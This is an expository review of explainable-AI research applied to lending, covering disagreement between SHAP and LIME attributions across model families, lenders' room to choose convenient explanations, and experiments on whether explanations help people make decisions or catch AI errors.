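*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same predictions get different attributions. The study trained four tree-based models and one linear model, a logistic regression, on each of 24 datasets. On average, all five models agreed on 68.3% of test cases. The study explained only those cases with SHAP and compared the models' attributions in pairs, making 93,510 comparisons. The rank correlation between the two models' attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models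 and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

A further experiment added neural networks and more linear models.

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree-based | 0.51 | 48.8% |
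| Linear and neural network | 0.51 | 46.9% |

The disagreements often concern features that people act on. For 200 people in a census dataset, a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression made identical predictions. Explanations of the boosted-tree model mainly listed marital status, relationship and occupation, while those of the logistic regression listed education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find reason to investigate only in the logistic regression's explanations.

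Part of the gap between model families may come from the explanation method. The study used Tree SHAP for trees and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, and the two methods fill in missing features differently. With LIME for both, on five datasets, the gap in average correlation was 0.08 instead of 0.26. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear surrogates. A controlled comparison also found perfect agreement within a family, but it compared one kind of boosted-tree model with itself under different random seeds, which probably change nothing at default settings.

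The paper includes a theorem that the gap between trees and linear models persists however much data there is, provided that some features act jointly. The theorem's assumptions are not very consistent. It requires the models to agree on every case, whereas the experiments kept only the cases on which they agreed. The proof that tree models converge on one explanation uses only the fact that they give the same outputs, so it would apply equally to a tree and a linear model with the same outputs, and there would be no gap between them. A gap can also arise when features never act jointly, although the paper states otherwise. For example, if risk fell with age and then rose again, a tree could follow the curve but a straight line could not. The disagreement measured in the experiments does not depend on the theorem.

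For single cases, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation over all pairs of k models that agree on the prediction:

R(x) = 2 / [k(k − 1)] × Σ ρ(φᵢ, φⱼ)

where φᵢ is the attribution for model i. Five models make ten pairs. Above 0.7, the explanation is likely to be stable across models. Between 0.5 and 0.7 it is tentative, and below 0.5 nobody should treat any single explanation as definitive. In a test that computed R from four models, explanations with R above 0.7 agreed with the fifth model's 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when R was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as the test, so they may work less well elsewhere. A lender also needs several trained models to compute R at all.

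For the two scorecards, R is −0.94 if the explanations are for the score and 1 if they are for the decision. A low R shows only that another reasonable model would have produced different reasons. It does not show that an explanation misdescribes the lender's own model or, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions, prove that the models work differently inside. The applicant has a stronger complaint when equally accurate models disagree about the loan itself. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that such disagreement gives the person grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective, and a stable explanation would not answer that question.

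### Room to choose a convenient explanation

A frank explanation could often embarrass the party that makes all these choices. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) separates cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may contest it. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model.

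Each of these choices can change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations for a prediction they shared. On German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) concludes that even in routine tuning, the settings developers try can determine which explanation they report.

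A lender that doesn't want applicants to question its utilisation records could use Shapley values of the score, name delinquency and inquiries, and truthfully say that it followed a published procedure. People can also deliberately make an explanation of a biased model look innocent.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the law's purposes in adversarial settings. An examiner must be able to query the model even to check that an explanation relates to it. They argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the model treats different groups.

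This is good advice for an auditor, but an applicant usually can't query the model, and statistics about groups won't show whether a wrong utilisation entry is why this person was refused the loan. Under the CJEU's 2025 ruling, European lenders also can't simply drop explanations.

Bordt and colleagues are right that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, but some statements about the decision are still true or false. For example, a court could have "With low card utilisation, you would have got the loan" checked with a single query. The lender can still choose which true statements to make, but a duty to disclose every single change that would have reversed the refusal would narrow that choice considerably. Fixing the method, settings and reference before any applications arrive would do the same, although the lender would still choose the model.

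A readable model doesn't remove the problem either. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings. Anyone can read the loan formula, yet it still supports two notices with no reason in common. Readability does allow an outsider with the formula to show what a notice left out.

### What to tell the applicant

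When explanations conflict, the lender should first work out why. If repeated runs disagree, it should enlarge the sample, and if two facts still change order between runs, it should name both without ranking them. If methods disagree, it should use the one that fits the applicant's question, following a rule it adopted before seeing the results. If models disagree, the lender owes the applicant the reasons from the model that made the decision. The lender should record a low reliability score in the auditor's file, and Thackshanaramana suggests that it could also refer the case to a human reviewer.

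Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how explanations vary over many runs, but leave open how to convey this to people without training. A table of rank correlations would not help a refused applicant. The fuller letter for the GDPR already names all four facts and both of the single changes that would have got the loan approved. The lender could add:

> We can't say which of the four facts counted most, because the answer depends on how we measure it. If any of the four entries is wrong, you can tell us and we will decide again.

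The letter would stay true if the lender reran SHAP or switched to LIME. The second lender could name the same two changes, even though it uses a different scorecard.

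## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can be accurate and stable but still not help the person who reads it. To test whether it helps, researchers have to give it to some people but not others and compare what they do.

Most such experiments involve people who get advice from an AI and then make the decision themselves. Haag (2026) pooled 33 of them in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who got an AI's prediction with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but the explanation added only 0.09 over the prediction alone. If accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points from person to person, 0.09 standard deviations is less than one point. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which could easily be chance, and 0.28 in those with the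 highest risk.

Haag found no clear difference between types of explanation. The effects were 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. These figures come from people who judge cases, so they don't show that a counterfactual explanation is useless to a refused applicant.

An experiment needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as 0.09. Smaller experiments will often produce conflicting results even if the true effect is the same in all of them.

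Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, used a stricter standard, comparing people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They analyzed 370 results from 74 earlier studies. When people got explanations but no feedback on whether their decisions were right, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, though this estimate rests on only 24 results and the true value could be below zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

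People probably need feedback to learn when an AI's reasons suggest its output is wrong. But a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Recent tests on realistic work had similar results. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a social impact challenge run through MIT Solve. The AI's recommendations improved their decisions. Adding written explanations made them follow the recommendations more often and challenge wrong ones less often, but did not improve their decisions further. In medicine, the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction,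 and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

### More correct decisions, fewer errors caught

An explanation can increase the total number of correct decisions and still do harm. Suppose loan officers judge 100 past loans with the help of an AI that judges 80 of them correctly. Every answer is yes or no, so an officer who overrules the AI when it is wrong makes the correct decision.

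| | Without explanations | With explanations | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 78 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| AI errors caught | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 79 | 80 |

With explanations, the officers made four more correct decisions, as the last row shows, but they became worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Their acceptance of right answers rose from 87.5% to 97.5%, and their acceptance of wrong answers rose from 75% to 95%, so they now catch one error instead of five. The bank would make even more correct decisions if it accepted every AI answer without consulting the officers.

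The explanations prevent eight cases in which an officer overrules a right answer, but they add four in which an officer accepts a wrong one. The bank is therefore worse off if accepting a wrong answer costs more than twice as much as overruling a right one.

The result also depends on how often the AI is right. If the officers' acceptance rates stay the same, explanations increase the number of correct decisions only when the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. With an AI that is right in 60 cases out of 100, explanations would reduce the number of correct decisions from 62.5 to 60.5 on average. Two research teams could therefore test the same explanation on the same kind of people, with AIs of different accuracy, and reach opposite conclusions. Reports of such tests should give the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

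In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which would take someone who is right 75% of the time to nearly 78%. But the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on the AI's predictions when a language model explained them. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

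In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by having 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, with or without explanations. Greater transparency was directly linked to fewer cases in which people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But it was also linked to more trust in the AI's competence and a feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome, which in turn were linked to more such cases. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but only measured trust and perceived responsibility, so their account of the causes is less certain.

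People can also follow an AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. The explanations raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have scored higher by copying its answers.

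### Deciding what to measure

The bank should choose its measure before the test, because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

| Outcome | How a lender could measure it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings of clarity or satisfaction | Whether the explanation is true or useful |
| Trust | Ratings of how far people trust the AI | Whether the AI deserves it |
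| Predicting the model | Officers say what the model will decide on new files | Whether those decisions are right |
| Deciding well | Share of correct decisions | Whether people add anything to the AI |
| Catching errors | Share of the AI's wrong answers that officers overrule | How many right answers they overrule as well |
| Contesting a decision | Share of applicants who find and challenge a false entry | Whether the lender corrects it |

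Tests of whether people can predict a model's output are easy to design badly, because an explanation can reveal the output. For example, anyone who sees Shapley values of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 and knows that the cutoff is 6 can add up the values and predict a refusal without understanding the model.

In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal designed two tests that avoid this. In one, people studied examples with explanations, then predicted the model's output for new inputs shown without explanations. In the other, they saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted the model's output after the input was changed. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases so that people couldn't do well just by giving the true answer. They tested five methods on film reviews and census records, and collected more than 2,100 predictions from students with some training in computer science or statistics. LIME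 helped with the census records, and a method based on similar examples helped in the second test. They found no clear evidence that the other methods helped.

Hase and Bansal also asked people whether each explanation showed why the system had done what it did. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) note in *Perceived System Predictability* that the answers did not predict how well people performed. Schuff and colleagues ran their own test with 200 people and a program that judged whether sentences were positive or negative. The program felt more predictable to people when they saw highlighted words than when they saw bar charts of the same numbers, but the format had no detectable effect on how well they predicted it. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people's predictions got worse, but the program seemed just as predictable to them. After the analysis adjusted for other differences,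 people who trusted the program more predicted it less well. A lender that chose between explanations only by asking its officers how they felt about them could easily pick the wrong one.

### Choosing the people and the task

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described three levels of testing, which differ in cost and in what they can establish.

- **Real users on the real task.** Loan officers decide on loan files. This can show whether the explanation improves those decisions, but experts are scarce and expensive, and the result may not hold at another bank.
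- **Lay people on a simplified task.** Online participants might predict what a small scorecard will do. This allows larger samples and can answer general questions, such as how many conditions people can keep in mind.
- **No people.** Researchers measure a property of the explanation, such as its length or its faithfulness to the model. This can weed out faulty methods, but it is evidence of a benefit only if earlier tests with people have linked that property to one.

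Testing explanations on a simplified task can give misleading results. In 2020 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared a test in which people predicted an AI's answer with one in which they made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Neither the results of the prediction test nor people's ratings predicted the results of the decision test.

Incentives can also affect whether people choose to see an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have made more money. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial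 or when borrowers' demographics were hidden. An experiment that shows everyone the explanation would detect the overrides but not the avoidance.

### Choosing what to compare it with

A test of explanations needs a group that gets the AI's answer without an explanation. If researchers compare only with people who get no help, they will credit the explanation with the benefit of the AI's advice, which accounts for most of the gain in Haag's analysis. A group with no help is still useful because it shows whether people needed the AI.

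A third comparison is with an empty, or "placebic", explanation, which has the form of a reason but adds no information. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people at a photocopier were asked to let someone go first to copy a few pages. When the person gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", 93% did, almost the same as with a real reason.

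*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME, an explanation method, raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so it is unclear whether LIME's choice of words contributed anything.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested empty explanations with chess puzzles. Online participants practised on up to ten puzzles with a computer that recommended the best move when they made a mistake. One group got no reasons. Another got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", where a fork is an attack on two pieces at once. All three groups then tried up to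 five puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest.

| Average score | No explanation | Empty explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test, without help | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

During practice, the group with empty explanations did significantly better than the group with none. In the test, it did significantly worse than the group with useful explanations, a difference that a trial ending after practice would have missed.

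The study's other claims have weaker support. Shymanski and colleagues set out to show that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied than none, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups. People given useful explanations also did not do significantly better on the test than people given none. The final analysis kept 208 of 371 test attempts, from 70 people, and seems to treat each attempt as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment shows what a good explanation could do rather than what SHAP or LIME does.

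### Experiments on catching an AI's mistakes

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants in which a linear model estimated New York apartment prices from either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its estimates. People who saw the formula with two features were best at predicting the model's estimates. But they followed its accurate estimates no more closely than other participants did, and people who could see the formula were worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from what was odd about the apartment. Understanding a model is evidently a different skill from noticing its errors, and even a simple, fully transparent model can make people worse at noticing them.

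In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether people and an AI could do better together than either alone. About 1,600 people judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews or answered questions from a law school entrance exam. The researchers chose AIs about as accurate as the participants, which leaves the most room for each to correct the other. The AI's advice improved performance. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the review tasks and estimated that each kind of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and 1 percentage points.

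In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study in *JAMA* in which 457 hospital clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI's predictions came from a normal model and others from one deliberately biased, for example, to always rate pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps over the X-ray.

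| Help given | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal AI, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Normal AI, with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased AI, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased AI, with heat map | −9.1 |

For the biased AI, the heat maps highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which could have warned a careful reader. Yet the difference of about two points between the last two rows was not statistically significant. This is the most direct test of whether explanations let doctors catch a faulty AI, as lawmakers and hospitals often hope. However, the clinicians worked online with written cases and might be more alert with their own patients.

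The loan experiment by He and colleagues, in which explanations made people give up right answers more often, supports the same conclusion. All these results concern an AI that is sometimes wrong and does not indicate when. People may not need an explanation to notice an AI's obvious errors.

### Can people verify the answer?

To explain these disappointing results, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in a 2024 article that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't. For example, solving a maze takes time, but if an AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A loan officer, however, can learn that delinquency added 3 points to an applicant's score, but this doesn't help them check whether the applicant will repay.

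The best evidence that explanations help when they make an AI's answer easier to check comes from experiments with mazes. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments with 731 people, in which they varied how hard the task was and how easily people could check the explanation. When a maze was hard and the explanation made checking easy, people accepted fewer wrong answers than when they saw only the AI's prediction. When checking the explanation took as much work as solving the maze, the explanation made little difference. Overreliance therefore isn't just laziness, since people seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

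Other results are harder to fit in. The heat maps in the *JAMA* study could show clinicians that the AI was relying on the wrong part of the image, but most clinicians did not benefit. Evidently, people don't always check the AI even when an explanation lets them. The lenders in Chan's study overrode the AI because they objected to its reasons, without verifying its predictions. The chess players who received useful explanations did well on later puzzles, where they had no answer to verify.

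Guo and colleagues dispute the claim on theoretical grounds, arguing that verifiability and usefulness coincide only if the explanation directly reveals the true answer. An explanation can also help by directing people to something they know and the AI doesn't. For example, a note that the AI is often wrong about people with short credit histories doesn't help the officer check the AI's answer about this applicant, but it could prompt the officer to consider that the bank recently cut the applicant's card limit. Fok and Weld's claim is therefore a useful design rule, but it doesn't hold in every case. If people can check an answer quickly, showing them how will probably help.

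Designers can also push people to think before they see the advice, for example by making them commit to their own answer first. *Show me the evidence* (2026) contrasts methods like this, which get people to consider the evidence for themselves, with methods that help them understand the AI. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

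### Bounding how much an explanation could help

If an explanation has no effect, it may be a bad explanation, or the task may leave no room for improvement. Guo and colleagues offer a way to tell these apart before running a large experiment. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how every piece of information relates to the outcome, and calculate how well this person would do with different information. Two quantities set the range:

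R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

R_X = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | X] ]

Here a is the action, s is the true state of the world, u is how good the action is in that state, and X is the information about the case. R₀ is the best average result for someone who must treat every case alike, and R_X is the best average result for someone who can use each case's information. R_X − R₀ is the most that better use of the information could add.

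The explanation doesn't appear in these formulas because it adds nothing for the ideal decision-maker. Software computes it from the case and the model's prediction, so it can't contain any information beyond what is already in those two. Explanations can help real people only because real people miss some of the information in the case.

The method then accounts for the decisions people make without the explanation, H. Let R_H be the best result the ideal decision-maker could get from H alone. The potential improvement from adding the explanation is R_X − R_H. Finally, a randomised experiment measures the explanation's actual effect, which is the average result with it minus the average result without it.

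In the example of the invented bank, suppose 60 of the 100 borrowers repaid and a perfect reader of the files would judge 85 correctly. Approving everyone gives 60 correct decisions, so using the files can add at most 25. The officers already get 75 right without explanations. If the best use of their decisions is to follow them, at most 10 more can be gained. The explanations added 4, and always following the AI would have added 5. If the perfect reader could get only 76 right, at most one more correct decision could be gained, and the bank would not need to run the trial.

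Guo and colleagues applied this method to the two experiments they reanalysed. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the reviews contained information they weren't using, so there was room for explanations to help. In the sentiment tasks, almost none of the explanations added useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They write that the method would have predicted the lack of improvement, although they did this analysis after the results were known.

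The accuracy of the limit depends on the data used to estimate it. With a few yes/no facts, a researcher can count how often each combination leads to default. With texts or images, every case is unique, so Guo and colleagues first sort similar cases into groups. Coarse groups lose information, which can make the estimated limit too low. The loan officer may also know things that aren't in the file. The researcher can detect this by checking whether the officer's decisions improve on the best predictions from the file alone. If they do, the researcher has to add those decisions to the information and raise the limit.

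### Language models as stand-ins for people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask language models to rate explanations instead. *XAI-ARENA* (Fleischhauer, Zharova et al., 2026) used GPT-5.4 to score explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and DiCE, on eight qualities such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability. The model was prompted to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and it produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings.

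To check the language model's ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to score six explanations of one prediction task. They then compared people's average scores with the model's for the four explanations that contained only text. Across the 32 pairs of averages (four explanations, each rated on eight qualities), the rank correlation was 0.69.

That correlation doesn't show that the model can tell a good explanation from a bad one. It would also be high if both people and the model gave every explanation high marks for clarity and low marks for transparency. Looking at each quality separately avoids this problem but leaves only four explanations to compare. People and the model ranked the four in the same order for simplicity. For actionability, which matters a great deal to a refused applicant, the correlation was −0.89, so the model nearly reversed people's order. With only four explanations,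 either result could be due to chance.

Even perfect agreement would show only that GPT-5.4 can predict what people say about an explanation. That measures how much people like the explanation, which is a poor guide to whether it improves their decisions. GPT-5.4's ratings of faithfulness are especially doubtful because it saw the explanation and a description of the case but could not test the model being explained. These ratings rose with the stability of the explanations (a correlation of 0.75) but were almost unrelated to the results of a test that removed the top-ranked features (−0.13). Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using their system to screen many explanations before a study with people, not to replace the study.

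Guo and colleagues used a language model to simulate decisions rather than opinions. The model judged from explanations whether another model had been trained on toxic comments, and its accuracy rose by up to 4 percentage points. A simulation like this can show that an explanation contains usable information, but it gives little indication of whether real lenders would read the explanation, because a language model has no bonus at stake.

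### Who benefits, and on which tasks

The clearest gains come from visual inspection by people who know what to look for. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) reports two preregistered experiments, in which the researchers fixed their analysis in advance. Factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Compared with the same AI without explanations, heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 among the radiologists. This fits Fok and Weld's account, because a worker can check the marked spot for a scratch. But heat maps added little for the neurosurgeons, so the format alone doesn't guarantee a benefit.

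Explanations can also help non-experts. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that people without medical training who read radiology reports more often made correct final judgements when the AI gave an explanation. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that gave clinicians a deliberate mix of correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved their overall performance, counting both the good advice they accepted and the bad advice they rejected. The review also found that people in some studies relied too much on the AI, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

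Explanations have also helped people learn a skill, as in the chess puzzles, and in some cases predict a simple model's outputs. The evidence is weakest for tasks like lending, where nobody can check the answer at the time and people get little feedback. A lender that gives its officers explanations should therefore slip some files with known AI errors into their work and count how many of the errors they catch.

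Experiments on people affected by decisions are much rarer, and they often measure acceptance, which is a good outcome only if the decision was right. An explanation that leads an applicant to accept a refusal based on someone else's late payment harms the applicant. *When AI becomes your boss*, in the Journal of Management Studies, reports that gig workers who understood and accepted an app's decisions felt more fairly treated. It also reports that very full explanations could backfire because the workers had little attention to spare, which is useful when deciding how long an explanation should be.

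The trial of mock refusals outlined for Glass-Box should therefore also include correct refusals, and groups that get only the decision or an uninformative letter ("your application did not meet our criteria"). A good explanation would increase challenges to false entries without increasing challenges to correct ones. If it increased both equally, it would have made people more suspicious but no better at finding mistakes.
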